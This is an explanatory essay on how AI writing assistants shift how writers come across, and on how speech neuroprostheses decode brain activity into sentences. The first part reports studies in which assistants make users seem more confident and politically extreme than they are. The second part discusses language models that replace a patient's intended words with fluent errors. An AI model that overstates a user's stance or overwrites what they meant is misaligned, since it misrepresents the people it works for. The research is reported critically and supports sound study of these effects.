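Suppose the council asks residents for a paragraph on the plan to close the centre to cars. Nora writes, "I think it might help with the air near the school, but I don't know how my mother would get to the doctor." She gives the same two points to an assistant, which returns, "Closing the centre to cars is a vital step towards cleaner air for our children. Access for older residents needs careful planning, but the benefits clearly outweigh the drawbacks." It includes both her points, she sees nothing false in it, and it reads better than her own version. She approves it without changing a word, although she is less sure than it suggests.

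But "might help" has become "a vital step", and a question she couldn't answer has become a drawback that somebody has apparently weighed. In the main study, writers like Nora changed the most. Those whose own paragraphs put them at the 10th percentile for perceived confidence seemed 18.3 points more confident with AI, while those at the 90th percentile gained only 2.6. If readers had placed Nora at 40 out of 100 based on her own paragraph, an 18.3-point gain would take her to about 58.

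Regression to the mean may explain some of this contrast. A paragraph that scores very low with its ten or so readers probably does so partly by chance, and a second paragraph by the same person would tend to score higher anyway. Regression can't explain all of it, because the spread of confidence ratings also narrowed, from a standard deviation of 24.1 to 20.5, and readers had more trouble telling hesitant writers from confident ones.

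Nora checked whether the assistant had her reasons right, and it did. She didn't check how strongly it put them, and since she leans towards the plan anyway, she didn't object to "clearly". Her standard was as low as that of the people Bhat and colleagues interviewed, some of whom came to check even less. After several good suggestions, two of them began pressing Tab before reading to the end of the sentence, and one took the polished prose as a sign that the assistant knew the subject. Nora could have defended "might help", but an official who reads "clearly" may fairly ask how she weighed the benefits against the drawbacks.

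### What writers say they want and what they approve

Röttger and colleagues also asked the writers to rate, from 0 to 100, how acceptable they would find different effects of AI assistance. Seeming clearer scored 80.8 and seeming more informative 72.5. Seeming more politically extreme scored 35.0, so writers on the whole objected to it. Yet they had approved, and usually preferred, paragraphs that made them seem more extreme.

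Perhaps they didn't know about the effect, or perhaps they knew and accepted it for the sake of better prose. To find out which, the researchers recruited 669 new writers and showed most of them a pop-up warning before they edited the AI paragraph and again before they chose between the two versions. One warning included the sentence "AI tends to make your political opinion seem more extreme". Another mentioned only welcome effects, such as clarity, and a third mentioned both. None of the warnings reliably changed how often writers edited or which paragraph they preferred. Without a warning, the figures were 23.1% and 57.8%.

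Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance is unlikely to explain the preference for AI text. This conclusion goes a little further than the result supports. A writer may know that AI tends to exaggerate and still not notice where it has exaggerated in her own paragraph, much as general warnings about slanted suggestions failed to protect people's attitudes in the autocomplete experiments. A more telling test would show writers how readers perceived their paragraphs. If Nora learned that readers thought she was far surer than she is, and still kept "clearly", the trade-off would be the better explanation.

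The researchers then tried to correct the model instead of the writer, in a test with 769 writers and 2,543 readers. They gave the models only bullet points, because that had produced the strongest polarising effect in the main study. With no intervention, AI paragraphs made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme. With a 113-word instruction to preserve the writer's stance, the figure was 6.2 points, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

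A more elaborate method worked better. The assistant wrote ten candidate paragraphs, and two reward models, which are models trained to predict the scores people would give, helped to choose among them. One predicted where readers would place each candidate on the scale from 0 to 100. The other used the writer's bullet points to predict where readers would place a paragraph that the writer had written alone. The system then calculated how much more extreme each candidate was:

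δ = |candidate's predicted stance − 50| − |writer's predicted stance − 50|

The system multiplied the size of δ by 0.688 if the candidate was too extreme and by 0.448 if it was too moderate, because more writers had objected to seeming too extreme than too moderate. It then picked the candidate with the lowest result. Suppose the writer's own paragraph would score 62. A candidate at 66 is 4 points too extreme, which gives 2.75. A candidate at 57 is 5 points too moderate, which gives 2.24, so the system picks it even though it is 1 point further from the writer's position.

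This cut the polarising effect from 7.4 to 3.4 points. It also cut the share of cases in which writers preferred the AI paragraph from 58.9% to 48.8%, probably because the gains in perceived confidence and clarity each shrank by about 27%. Readers who find a writer extreme also tend to find her confident and clear, so it is hard to reduce one impression without reducing the others. The result fits poorly with the common view that writers approve text because it matches their opinions. If that were so, a version closer to their stance should have pleased them more.

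### Effects on readers

Röttger and colleagues used a trust game to test whether readers respond to inflated confidence. For each of four paragraphs, 802 readers received 20p and decided how much to give its author. They knew that the researchers would triple the money and believed that the author would then choose how much to return. Readers gave 1.56p more when the paragraph was AI-assisted. The increase was 0.58p for AI paragraphs that differed little from the writer's own and 2.49p for those that differed most.

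Another 7,996 readers rated their agreement with propositions before and after reading a paragraph. AI-assisted paragraphs shifted their ratings 1.41 points further than human ones on a 100-point scale. This advantage rose to 2.87 points where distortion was high and disappeared where distortion was low.

The distortion may not have caused the extra trust and persuasion. The researchers selected the pairs of paragraphs that readers had rated most and least alike, rather than assigning distortion at random. AI tends to change a weak paragraph more than a strong one, so the human paragraphs in the high-distortion pairs were probably weaker and easier to improve on. The measure of distortion also averaged over 20 attributes, including clarity and informativeness, and people have good reason to find a clear, informative paragraph more persuasive. Even so, the writers whom readers misjudged most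 also gained most from AI.

These results come from people with little at stake, writing about British politics with models from mid-2025. Someone whose job depends on a text may edit it more carefully. Newer models may distort differently, but some of these distortions will probably persist for as long as developers train models to produce what users prefer.

### Signing a text without feeling that it is one's own

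Psychologists call the feeling that something is one's own "psychological ownership." Ownership in Maslen and Rainey's sense depends instead on whether the content represents the person. Nora could feel attached to a paragraph that overstates her view, or feel no attachment to one that states it exactly.

Draxler and colleagues studied this feeling in 2022, using GPT-3. In their first experiment, 30 people produced four postcards from an imagined trip to New York. They wrote one themselves, edited up to 30 words of an AI postcard, chose another from three AI versions, and simply received the last. They then posted the cards on a website with a blank author field. When asked who the text should belong to, participants mostly leaned towards the AI for the three cards it had written. Being able to edit or choose made no reliable difference. Yet for each kind of AI postcard, only six or seven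 of the 30 people mentioned the AI in the author field. The researchers called this the AI ghostwriter effect, in which people put their names to AI text they don't feel is theirs, without crediting the AI.

The form used to declare authorship seems to matter a great deal. In a second experiment, 96 people received a finished postcard and chose its author or authors from a list that included the AI, and 71 of them named the AI. In the first experiment, which had a blank author field, 7 out of 30 named the AI for the card they simply received. The two experiments differed in other ways too, but a blank field invites people to enter their own name out of habit. When participants believed that a human ghostwriter called Sasha had written the card, 79 of the 96 credited Sasha. They also felt less ownership of Sasha's text than of the AI's, which fits the many comments describing the AI as a tool.

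More recent work has found the same gap. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) cites a study by Wasi and others in which people were willing to claim authorship of AI content they didn't feel they owned. In *Who Owns the Text?* (Zhang, Bu and Dhillon, 2026), 176 people wrote an email unaided, then a proposal and a cover letter with AI suggestions, in varying order. The suggestions came only on request, one sentence at a time. On a seven-point scale, felt ownership was about 1.0 point lower for the proposal than for the email and 0.85 lower for the cover letter. Each kind of help was paired with a different document, so some of the drop may come from how people feel about proposals and cover letters.

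The feeling can also change while someone is writing. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *Authorship Drift*, had 302 people write an argumentative essay with a chatbot and rate, at each exchange, how confident they were of finishing alone and how much they trusted the model. Confidence generally fell and trust rose. People who lost confidence were more likely to ask the model to edit their text directly, whereas those who lost it and then recovered asked for more feedback. Those whose confidence held steady contributed more of the final essay and felt more like its author. The study didn't control who lost confidence, so it is unclear whether losing confidence led people to hand over more of the work or the reverse. Difficulty with the essay may also have caused both.

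People also don't reliably remember what they contributed. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) asked 184 people to come up with ideas for solving problems and write a sentence about each idea, with or without a chatbot at each step. A week later, participants tried to identify the source of each idea and sentence. When the AI had helped with the idea and the person had written the sentence alone, the odds of attributing the idea correctly were 95% lower than when the person had done both alone. Someone who would otherwise be right nine times out of ten would be right about three times out of ten. Participants also overestimated their accuracy. If Nora had rewritten the line about shoppers in her own words, she might well believe a week later that she had thought of it.

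### Changing the assistant

Several research teams have tried to restore writers' sense of ownership by redesigning the tools, for example by delaying the AI's help. In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people for ideas in support of a health claim. Half could use a language model from the start, and half had to save three ideas of their own first. The second group rated their ownership at 4.99 out of 7, compared with 3.97 in the first, and their ideas overlapped less with the model's. Writers in *It Felt a Bit Eerie* (2026) had a similar preference. They welcomed suggestions while writing if they were short of ideas, but disliked being influenced when they had strong ideas of their own, and one said they would "just want it to stay quiet" at those times.

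Delaying AI text until a writer has drafted her own protects her ideas better than it protects how strongly she states them. Everyone in the main study by Röttger and colleagues had finished a paragraph before seeing the AI's, and the distortions still appeared. They were smaller when the model received more of the writer's own text. Across the 20 attributes that readers rated from 0 to 100, the average shift was 10.5 points when the model received only the agreement rating and 10.2 when it received bullet points. When the model had the full paragraph, the shift was 6.0 points if it was told to "improve" the text and 4.8 if it was told to "rewrite" it.

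Another approach makes people work harder for the text. In *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (Joshi and Vogel, 2025), 29 people asked an AI for short stories. With an ordinary button, the median prompt was 15 words and the median feeling of ownership was 28 out of 100. When people had to hold the button down for up to a minute unless they wrote more, the medians rose to 35 words and 41 points. When they had to move a slider up and down as many as 225 times, the medians were 49 words and 47.5 points. Everyone used the ordinary button first, so practice may account for some of the increase.

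Participants' sense of ownership was more closely related to mental demand than to prompt length. In a second experiment, AI suggestions for extending the prompt brought its median length to over 150 words with both techniques, but participants did not reliably feel more ownership than without the suggestions. Although moving a slider adds nothing to a story, one participant in the first experiment said that doing so had created a deeper connection to the story "since I sort of had to work for it".

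Matching the writer's style has a similar drawback. Zhang and colleagues based half of their participants' suggestions on a sample of earlier writing. This raised felt ownership by about 0.43 points, but it also raised the share of AI text in the documents by about five percentage points, so people felt more like authors even though they had written a smaller share of the text. Draxler and colleagues had found no benefit from personalised text, but with 15 people in each group they could easily have missed one this small. In Zhang and colleagues' study, presenting the assistant as a writing coach called Emma did not prevent the loss of ownership.

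Designs that show writers what the AI contributed seem more promising, because writers can check it. *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025) describes an earlier system that tracked where each piece of text came from and increased writers' sense of agency and ownership by prompting them to think about the AI's part. *AnchoredAI* (2025) reports that both also increased when the AI's comments were attached to particular passages, which leaves the revising to the writer.

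### What approval settles

Nora becomes the principal of the council paragraph when she approves it, and others may hold her to it. Her approval is also some evidence of what she thinks, because people do reject text they dislike. She would probably have deleted a sentence that opposed the plan, or one that gave her mother's trips to the doctor as a reason for it.

Approval is much weaker evidence of how sure she is, since she can approve "clearly outweigh" because she agrees with the general direction. It also can't show whether a reason had influenced her before she read it, or whether she could defend it if the shopkeeper asked. The comparison with ghostwriters and editors is least convincing here. A good speechwriter asks the minister how far she is willing to go, and an editor who strengthens a claim can check with the columnist that it still holds. The writers in the study by Röttger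 and colleagues told the researchers how confident they were in their opinions, but nobody gave the models those answers.

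## How a speech neuroprosthesis turns brain activity into sentences

Every word that Martin's decoder prints is an estimate based on electrical activity in his brain. The steps between recording that activity and printing the word determine how much of the estimate comes from him and how much from a language model.

### From electrodes to speech sounds

*A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (Willett, Kunz and colleagues, 2023) describes a design that many later text decoders follow. The participant, a woman with ALS known as T12, could still make sounds but could not speak intelligibly. Surgeons had placed four small grids of electrodes in her brain. The signals for decoding came from two grids, each 3.2 millimetres across, in the ventral premotor cortex, a region involved in moving the lips, tongue, jaw and larynx. The other two were in part of Broca's area, which textbooks have long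 linked to speech production, but they picked up almost nothing useful.

Other teams lay electrodes on the surface of the brain, where they cover a wider area but record in less detail. The review *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* reports that one such system reached a median of 78 words per minute, with a quarter of the words wrong.

The position of the electrodes matters for authorship. Olak, Boccato and Ferrante (2026), in *Decoding the decoder*, expect activity in the speech motor cortex to reflect mainly how a person plans to move their mouth, and much less what they mean. Martin's electrodes may therefore pick up his attempt to pronounce "mixed", but probably very little about what happened to his medicine. If the sounds are unclear, the decoder has to use patterns in other people's sentences to choose a word that makes sense.

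In the tests, T12 read a sentence on a screen, waited for a signal and tried to say it, either aloud or by silently mouthing the words, which she found less tiring. (Researchers have also begun to decode inner speech, which involves no attempt to move.) Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network used her recorded brain activity to calculate probabilities for each of 39 phonemes (the speech sounds of English), for a silence between words, and for a "blank", meaning no new sound.

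Because T12's speech was unintelligible, the researchers could not tell exactly when she began each sound, so they could not label the recordings moment by moment. They used a training method called connectionist temporal classification, which adds up the probabilities of every timing that gives the right sequence of sounds. The method merges repeated sounds and drops blanks, so "n, n, blank, o, t, t" and "n, o, blank, t" both count as "not".

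Brain recordings also change from day to day. T12 attempted 260 to 480 sentences at the start of each test day, and recording them and retraining the network took 140 minutes on average. When Olak and colleagues later tested a decoder on days that were not in its training data, error rates rose by about 6 percentage points at first, and by 10 to 13 points as the gap in time grew.

### From speech sounds to a sentence

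In T12's live tests with a large vocabulary, the network got 19.7% of the phonemes wrong. If these errors occurred independently, it would decode a four-phoneme word correctly only about 42% of the time (0.803⁴), yet the complete system got roughly three in four words right. This calculation exaggerates the difference because errors tend to cluster, but the rest of the pipeline clearly corrected many words.

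The repair begins with a pronouncing dictionary of 125,000 words, which rules out most sequences of sounds. The software then runs a beam search, which extends many candidate sentences in parallel as new sounds arrive and keeps only those with the best scores. The scores depend partly on an n-gram model, a simple language model that estimates each word's probability from the few words before it. T12's version used the previous two words, and later versions use four. As she tried to speak, she could see the current best guess on the screen.

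Some choices depend entirely on the language model. In *LightBeam*, Feghhi, Hu and colleagues (2026) give the example of "there" and "they're", which sound the same. A search that discards "they're" too early because "there" is more common can never produce "They're happy", so their decoder keeps both spellings until later words help to distinguish them. Such words take the same mouth movements, so the model's choice between them does not override anything the speaker did.

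In many systems, the search then passes its best 100 sentences to a large language model, which scores each one as a whole. The software combines these scores with the earlier ones and picks the highest-scoring sentence. But the large model cannot recover a sentence that the search has dropped, so LightBeam uses the model about once a second during the search. Using the model only at the end raised the share of wrong words from 14.2% to 17.2% on recordings from T12, and from 6.4% to 8.3% on recordings from T15, the man who later used his implant at home. LightBeam also needs about 10 gigabytes of memory instead of 320, which would make it easier to run a decoder on a user's own computer. However, words on the screen may flicker when the two language models score sentences differently.

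When T12 had finished a sentence, she pressed a button to fix the text, and a text-to-speech program read it aloud.

### How the decoder combines the signal and the prior

In simplified form, the decoder gives each candidate sentence this score:

score(W) = log P(X | W) + a log P(W)

Here X is the recorded signal and W is a sentence. The first term, the signal score, measures how well the brain activity fits that sentence. The second is the logarithm of the language model prior, multiplied by a, the weight developers give it. When a = 1, the rule follows from Bayes' theorem, which states that the probability of a sentence given the signal is proportional to P(X | W) × P(W). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Since the logarithm of a probability below one is negative, the chosen sentence is the one whose total is closest to zero.

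Real systems only approximate the first term. The formula uses the probability of the signal given a sentence, but the network estimates the probability of sounds given the signal. The calculation also treats successive outputs as independent, although they overlap heavily, so it can count much the same evidence several times. Developers correct for this by trial and error. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *A cross-species neural foundation model for end-to-end speech decoding*, multiplied the signal score by 0.325 before combining it with the language model scores. Other things being equal, this ranks sentences the same way as roughly tripling the weight on the prior.

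Suppose Martin's doctors propose an operation, and he tries to say "I do not want the surgery." The scores in this example are invented:

| Candidate sentence | Signal score | Prior score | Total with a = 1 | Total with a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I do not want the surgery | −10 | −14 | −24 | −17 |
| I do want the surgery | −12 | −11 | −23 | −17.5 |

With a = 1, the decoder outputs the wrong sentence, even though Martin's brain activity fitted the intended one better. If these are natural logarithms, it fitted about seven times as well, but the language model makes the wrong sentence about twenty times as probable before the decoder uses any signal. The decoder outputs the intended sentence when a is below 2/3, for example at a = 0.5.

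Lowering the prior's weight would let through some errors that the prior would have corrected when the signal points to the wrong word. Developers usually look for the weight that produces the fewest errors across many test sentences, but that weight may work badly when people say something unusual. A lower weight also does not help when the signal fits two sentences equally well, as with "missed" and "mixed", because the prior then determines the choice at any positive weight.

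The same weight can also give different results on different days. Suppose the recording gets worse, and the signal score of "I do want the surgery" rises from −12 to −11 while the other stays at −10. With a still at 0.5, the totals are now −17 for the sentence Martin intended and −16.5 for the wrong one, so the system drops the "not" again. When the signal distinguishes less clearly between sentences, the language model determines more of the output.

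A language model might give the sentence without "not" a higher probability partly because it is shorter. Each extra word multiplies the probability by a number below one, so shorter sentences tend to score better. Decoders such as LightBeam compensate by adding a fixed bonus for every word. In the example with a = 1, any bonus above 1 would restore the "not", because the intended sentence is one word longer. But too large a bonus would make the decoder insert words that Martin never tried to say.

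### Why fluent errors are hard to notice

If the device had said "I do nod wand the surgery", the surgeon would have asked Martin to repeat it, but "I do want the surgery" gives the surgeon no reason to ask. In *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026), Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues warn that a strong language model can hide errors in decoding the brain signal behind plausible wording. They argue this without reporting a test on listeners, but there is good reason to expect the effect. People often catch a mishearing because it breaks a rule of grammar or makes no sense in context. A language model gives such sentences low scores, so the errors that remain mostly sound right.

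The listener may also expect the same sentence to which the model assigned a high probability. If most patients who discuss an operation at this stage go on to accept it, the wrong sentence will seem likely to the surgeon too. Martin's wife, who has heard him argue against the operation for weeks, is much better placed to notice the error.

Khajehnejad and colleagues recommend that decoders show when they are uncertain or withhold doubtful output. In the example with a = 1, the two totals differ by only 1. If the scores were exact and no other sentence were possible, the decoder would give "I do want the surgery" a probability of 73% and the opposite 27%. On a screen or in a synthetic voice, that sentence seems as certain as one with a probability of 99%.

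### What the language model adds to accuracy

Olak and colleagues point out that word error rate, the usual measure of accuracy, reflects both the neural network and the language model that follows it. Phoneme error rate measures more directly how well the network decodes speech sounds from the brain signal. The table compares the two measures for decoders by Willett and colleagues (2023), Zhang and colleagues (2025) and Olak and colleagues (2026). "Reanalysed" means that the researchers later ran the decoder on recorded signals.

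| Decoder | Participant | Phonemes wrong | Words wrong | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, 50-word vocabulary | T12 | 21.4% | 9.1% | Live |
| 2023, 125,000-word vocabulary | T12 | 19.7% | 23.8% | Live |
| 2023, same signals, better language model | T12 | 19.7% | 17.4% | Reanalysed |
| 2025, one pretrained network | T12 | 14.4% | 6.4% | Reanalysed |
| 2025, one pretrained network | T15 | 7.1% | 4.1% | Reanalysed |
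| 2026, with rescoring | T12 | 14.3% | 19.4% | Reanalysed |

The 2023 results show the language model's contribution most clearly. A better model removed more than a quarter of the word errors from the same phoneme output. With the 50-word vocabulary, the network decoded phonemes slightly less accurately, but the system got far more words right because it had so few to choose from. Willett and colleagues argued that good performance did not rely too heavily on a language model, since the raw phonemes often formed sensible sequences. Getting four in five phonemes right is far better than chance, but it would leave many words wrong without further correction.

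By contrast, the 2026 network from Olak and colleagues decoded T12's phonemes better than an earlier system by Li and others, but got about three times as many words wrong. The earlier system got 15.3% of phonemes wrong but only 5.8% of words, because it combined several models and relied much more on language models to refine its output. The two teams tested on different sentences, which may explain some of the gap in word errors, but hardly all of it.

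The best-known live result came from T15. Card and others reported in *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* (2024) that over more than eight months, his implant got 97.5% of words right with a 125,000-word vocabulary, as *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* notes. T15 had 256 electrodes in the speech motor cortex, twice as many as T12's decoder used. Willett and colleagues estimated that doubling the number of electrodes would cut word errors by nearly half. The improvement was far larger than that, so the extra electrodes can explain only part of it. Even at this accuracy, about one in six sentences as long as Martin's seven-word complaint would contain a mistake if errors fell at random.

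Since then, research teams have competed on public recordings from T12 and T15. Zhang and colleagues trained their network on 367 hours of recordings from people and monkeys, then adapted it to each participant. For T15, they trained 29 versions of the network and used GPT-4 to merge the outputs, which lowered the word error rate from 4.1% to 1.76%. Feghhi and colleagues got close to 2% with a smaller, openly available language model that worked from ten candidate sentences. Both results came from recordings rather than live use. The network used by Zhang and colleagues draws on brain activity from before and after each moment, so it would need changes before anyone could use it in conversation.

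In merging, the language model writes the final sentence itself, whereas in rescoring it only ranks sentences that the search has assembled from decoded sounds. A merging model can therefore produce a sentence that was not among the candidates. On average, this comes closer to what participants were trying to say, but if such a system changed "mixed" to "missed", "missed" might not have come from any of the decoders. Khajehnejad and colleagues say that an AI system becomes a co-author when it paraphrases or predicts continuations, and a merging model is closer to that than one that only ranks sentences.

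Test results may also overstate the accuracy of language models that developers have fitted to the tests. Feghhi and colleagues trained theirs on sentences from the same sets of recordings. Without that step, the word error rate rose from 14.2% to 15.9% for T12 and from 6.4% to 7.3% for T15. The survey *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026) notes that LightBeam differs from the older decoder in both its language models and this adaptation, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the new search method. A model adapted to test sentences may also be less helpful with sentences unlike them, such as a complaint about a night nurse.

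### What word error rate leaves out

Word error rate is the number of substituted, missing and added words divided by the number of words the person intended. If a decoder drops "not" from the six-word sentence "I do not want the surgery", the error rate is one in six, or 16.7%, and a refusal becomes consent. Dropping "the" instead gives the same error rate but barely changes the meaning. An average over thousands of words does not show how many errors are of each kind, so Khajehnejad and colleagues suggest reporting errors of sound, wording and meaning separately.

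A decoder limited to 50 words can also score well on sentences made from those words while being unable to produce any other word, such as "surgery". *A Common Measure of Communication for Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) proposes measuring how much information a decoder's output gives about the intended word, with intended words drawn from a stated sample of real communication. This would lower a decoder's score for missing vocabulary. But the measure is also an average, so it would not show how often a refusal is decoded as consent.

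Researchers also need to know what the person intended. In the tests above, participants copied sentences from a screen, so researchers could check the output against the original text. In free conversation, usually only the speaker can say what the correct sentence was. Paradromics reports that its device decoded the first free sentence from its first participant in real time, exactly as she intended. When an investigator asked what she would say to someone considering the surgery, her answer began "Don't be afraid", and the company reports that every word matched what she intended. If the device had missed "Don't", it would have reversed her advice. Both examples are encouraging, but a few sentences in a company announcement cannot establish an error rate.

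### Turning brain activity directly into a voice

Some systems turn brain activity into a voice without first decoding it into text. *An instantaneous voice-synthesis neuroprosthesis* (2025), by Maitreyee Wairagkar and others at the University of California, Davis, describes a live test of one with a man with ALS. The software continuously predicted acoustic features of his intended speech from the activity at 256 electrodes, and a program called a vocoder turned them into sound. He heard the voice as he tried to speak. Sergey Stavisky, the paper's senior author, told UC Davis that decoding into text is "akin to text messaging", while voice synthesis is more like a voice call.

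Because the system did not have to choose words from a dictionary, the man could say made-up words and sounds such as "hmm". He could also turn a statement into a question, stress a particular word and sing simple melodies. Scientific American reported that earlier implants had produced only monotone speech. *Full‐Stack Architectures for Intelligent Brain‐Computer Interfaces* reports that the system also produced little unwanted speech when he coughed or other people were talking.

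Khajehnejad and colleagues put the processing time at 10 milliseconds, and the sound followed the brain activity by about 25 milliseconds in all. In ordinary conversation, the gap between speakers is often only a few hundred milliseconds, so someone whose system has to finish a sentence before speaking it can easily miss their turn to speak.

The voice was hard to understand, despite the short delay. Listeners chose the correct transcript of a sentence from several options 94.3% of the time, but when they had to write down what they heard, they understood only about 56% of it. Writing down the words is closer to conversation, where listeners have no list of possible sentences. T15's text decoder, by comparison, got 97.5% of words right.

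*Brain2Speech-Net* (2026) makes a similar comparison using recordings from one participant. It reports that on new sentences, systems with a 125,000-word language model made the fewest errors, with 22.9% of words wrong, or 20.6% after rescoring by a large model. On sentences from its training data, the direct system came within a percentage point of the text-based one. Its difficulty was therefore mainly with new sentences, where a language model's information about likely word sequences helps.

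The two kinds of system probably also fail in different ways. If a direct system decodes "not" badly, the surgeon may hear a mumble between "do" and "want" and ask Martin what he said. Listeners often fill in an unclear word from context, much as the language model does, but they at least have a chance to notice that it was unclear. A direct system could still turn one word into another that sounds clear, and nobody appears to have tested whether people catch more of the serious errors with a direct system.

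UC Davis researchers reported results in November 2026 that suggest speech from direct synthesis is becoming much easier to understand. According to an AI-generated summary accompanying the article in The Straits Times, the delay is 10 milliseconds and reanalysis raised word intelligibility to 94%. That figure is not comparable with the 94.3% from 2025, which measured how often listeners picked the right transcript. It also appears to come from running a better decoder on recorded signals, since, according to the summary, experts still want to see real-time tests.

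Direct synthesis relies less on word prediction, but what a decoder has learned from other speech can still influence the result. The University of California's *Brain2voice 2.0* describes a UC Davis system that predicts phonemes and "acoustic tokens" alongside acoustic features. It is unclear whether the November results came from this system. Predicting phonemes could make the voice clearer by shifting unclear sounds towards recognisable ones, but it could also make a wrong sound clearer, so that the surgeon would not hear the mumble that might have prompted a question.

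## What control users have over decoded speech and drafted replies

No decoder gets every word right, so Martin needs ways to stop or repair a sentence before other people act on it. Ethicists who study speech neuroprostheses distinguish executory control, which covers whether and when to say something, from guidance control, which covers what to say and how to word it. If Martin's device voiced a complaint he was only considering, he would have lost executory control. If he decided to complain and the device said "missed" for "mixed", he would have kept executory control but lost some guidance control.

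*The ethical significance of user-control in AI-driven speech-BCIs*, a 2024 review by van Stuijvenberg, Samlal and colleagues, draws the line slightly differently. It counts choosing a goal, such as making a complaint, as executory control, and uses "guidance" only for steering the words as they come. On either definition, guidance control is harder to provide, because people often start talking before they know exactly what they will say, and a language model fills in whatever the signal leaves open. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues imagine a user who accepts the result with the thought "Yes, I guess that's what I meant!" They found several proposals for signals that start or stop a device, but no settled design for guidance control. Pausing to review the finished text only gives the user another chance to accept or reject it.

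Sankaran, Moses and colleagues (2023), in *Recommendations for promoting user agency in the design of speech neuroprostheses*, proposed a separate detector for attempts to speak, a highly reliable signal for commands, tools for correcting errors, and adjustable settings. T15, identified as Casey Harrell in Harrell and Card's *Living life through a brain-computer interface*, uses a system at home that now has some version of each. His long record of home use shows how these controls work outside a laboratory, though only for one person.

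### Starting the decoder

Harrell cannot switch the device on by himself. Each morning his wife starts the computers, cleans the skin around the connectors on his head and plugs in the cables. Setup takes about 20 minutes, and he has then used the system for up to 19 hours without further help. Once researchers no longer had to be present, he used it on 364 of 397 days.

The software detects when he is trying to speak, so he can begin a sentence without pressing anything. Sankaran and colleagues recommend this kind of detector partly to protect privacy, since the decoder then runs only when the user seems to be speaking. They cite an earlier system that detected 98% of attempted words.

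When Harrell fell asleep with the system running, it sometimes mistakenly detected speech and decoded nonsense, according to the *Peer Review File*, the published exchange between the researchers and the journal's reviewers. The researchers counted 3,714 "sentences" from periods when the eye tracker had not found his gaze for at least two minutes and he was probably tired or asleep, compared with 139,364 from periods when he was alert. He later got an option to turn speech detection off.

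Hearing other people talk could also cause false starts, because listening activates some of the same brain areas as speaking. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025) tested this with seven short words. Their software used the brain activity of T16, a woman who had had a stroke, to identify 92% of the words she heard and 80% of the words she tried to say. If Martin's device treated listening as speaking, it might print the manager's words as his.

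A separate start signal would reduce this risk. Sankaran and colleagues suggest a glance at a button or an attempted hand movement, which produces brain activity that is easy to distinguish from speech. The signal has to suit the user, since ALS can eventually affect eye movements too.

### Between thinking and saying

Most speech neuroprostheses decode attempted speech, but many people also talk silently in their heads. Kunz and colleagues compared this inner speech with attempted speech in four people with paralysis, including Harrell, T12 and T16. For each word, inner speech produced much the same pattern in the motor cortex as attempted speech, only weaker. A decoder trained on attempted speech alone could decode inner speech better than chance.

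Three participants then tried a decoder for inner speech in real time, imagining sentences that the researchers had given them. With a 50-word vocabulary, the decoder got between 14% and 33% of the words wrong. Two participants also tried a 125,000-word vocabulary, with word error rates from 26% to 54%. The best result with the larger vocabulary was about 74% accuracy, but the test was short, and the 95% confidence interval for its error rate ran from about 16% to 32%. The participants preferred imagining the words to attempting them because it took less effort and looked more natural, which gives developers a good reason to pursue inner speech despite its lower accuracy.

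The researchers also looked for inner speech that nobody had asked for. Harrell and T16 silently counted shapes of one colour in a crowded grid, and the decoded numbers tended to rise during each count. The language model for this analysis contained only number words and ignored their order, so it could not have produced the rising pattern. In another test, participants thought about things such as a favourite film quotation. The decoder produced more words than when they tried to clear their minds, but most of the output was gibberish. The researchers did not publish the output, partly to protect the participants' privacy.

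Nobody has decoded complete, intelligible sentences from free-form thought in this way. Frank Willett, the study's senior author, said in *Study of promising speech-enabling interface offers hope for restoring communication* (Goldman, 2025) that accidental decoding by current devices "would probably just result in garbled output". With stronger language models, though, a fragment of thought might come out as a clear statement that the user had neither said nor thought.

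Kunz and colleagues tested two safeguards. In one, meant for devices that decode attempted speech, they added examples of inner speech to the training data and labelled them as silence. On recorded signals, the retrained decoder produced very little output during inner speech and decoded attempted speech as well as before. This probably worked because trying to speak changes the overall level of brain activity in a way that imagining speech does not. They found this "motor-intent" signal even in a man who could move only his eyes. They have not yet tested the retrained decoder live.

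Researchers have tested a password for devices that decode inner speech. The system ignores everything until the user imagines a particular phrase, and Goldman gives "as above, so below" as an example. In live tests with T12, the system correctly recognised the password, or its absence, 98.75% of the time, equivalent to one error in 80 trials. Harrell produces about 410 sentences on an average day of use. If he had to unlock the system for each one, the same error rate would mean about five failures a day. Some would leave the system locked when he wanted to speak, and others might unlock it when he did not.

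The boundary matters for authorship because people silently try out claims that they then reject. While deciding about the operation, Martin might think "I do want the surgery" and, a moment later, "No, I don't." If the device voiced the first thought, every word would have come from him, yet he would not have told the surgeon anything. On the accounts of assertion described earlier, he commits himself to a claim by putting it to someone, not by considering it. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues add that people who fear such leaks may not feel free to think a decision through.

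### Reading and correcting the words

Harrell's words appear on a monitor about a fifth of a second after he tries to say them. When he finishes, he selects a "Done" button with his eyes or waits six seconds. The software then reprocesses the whole recording and rescores the most likely sentences. With the newer decoder, this takes a median of 1.8 seconds. The final sentence may differ from the one he watched appear, so he has to read it again.

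He then marks the sentence "correct", "one word wrong", "mostly correct" or "incorrect". The researchers asked him to be strict, so "cat" for "cats" counts as an error. His ratings also affect later sentences, because the decoder continues to train on those he marks as correct. If he marked a wrong sentence as correct, the decoder would train on the error.

*A Personalized and Adaptable User Interface* (Peracha, Iacobacci and colleagues, 2026) describes how the user and the researchers developed the correction tools over 22 months. At first he had to repeat the whole sentence, then he could choose from a list of alternative sentences, and later he could replace single words. The latest version also lets him add, delete or type words. Over three versions of the screen, his average time per correction rose from 19 to 34 to 62 seconds, while the share of sentences he fully corrected went from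 40% to 41% to 59%.

He made 91% of his successful corrections word by word. These corrections took 46 seconds on average, for sentences averaging 18 words. At his usual 56 words per minute, he could say a sentence of that length in about 19 seconds, less than half the time.

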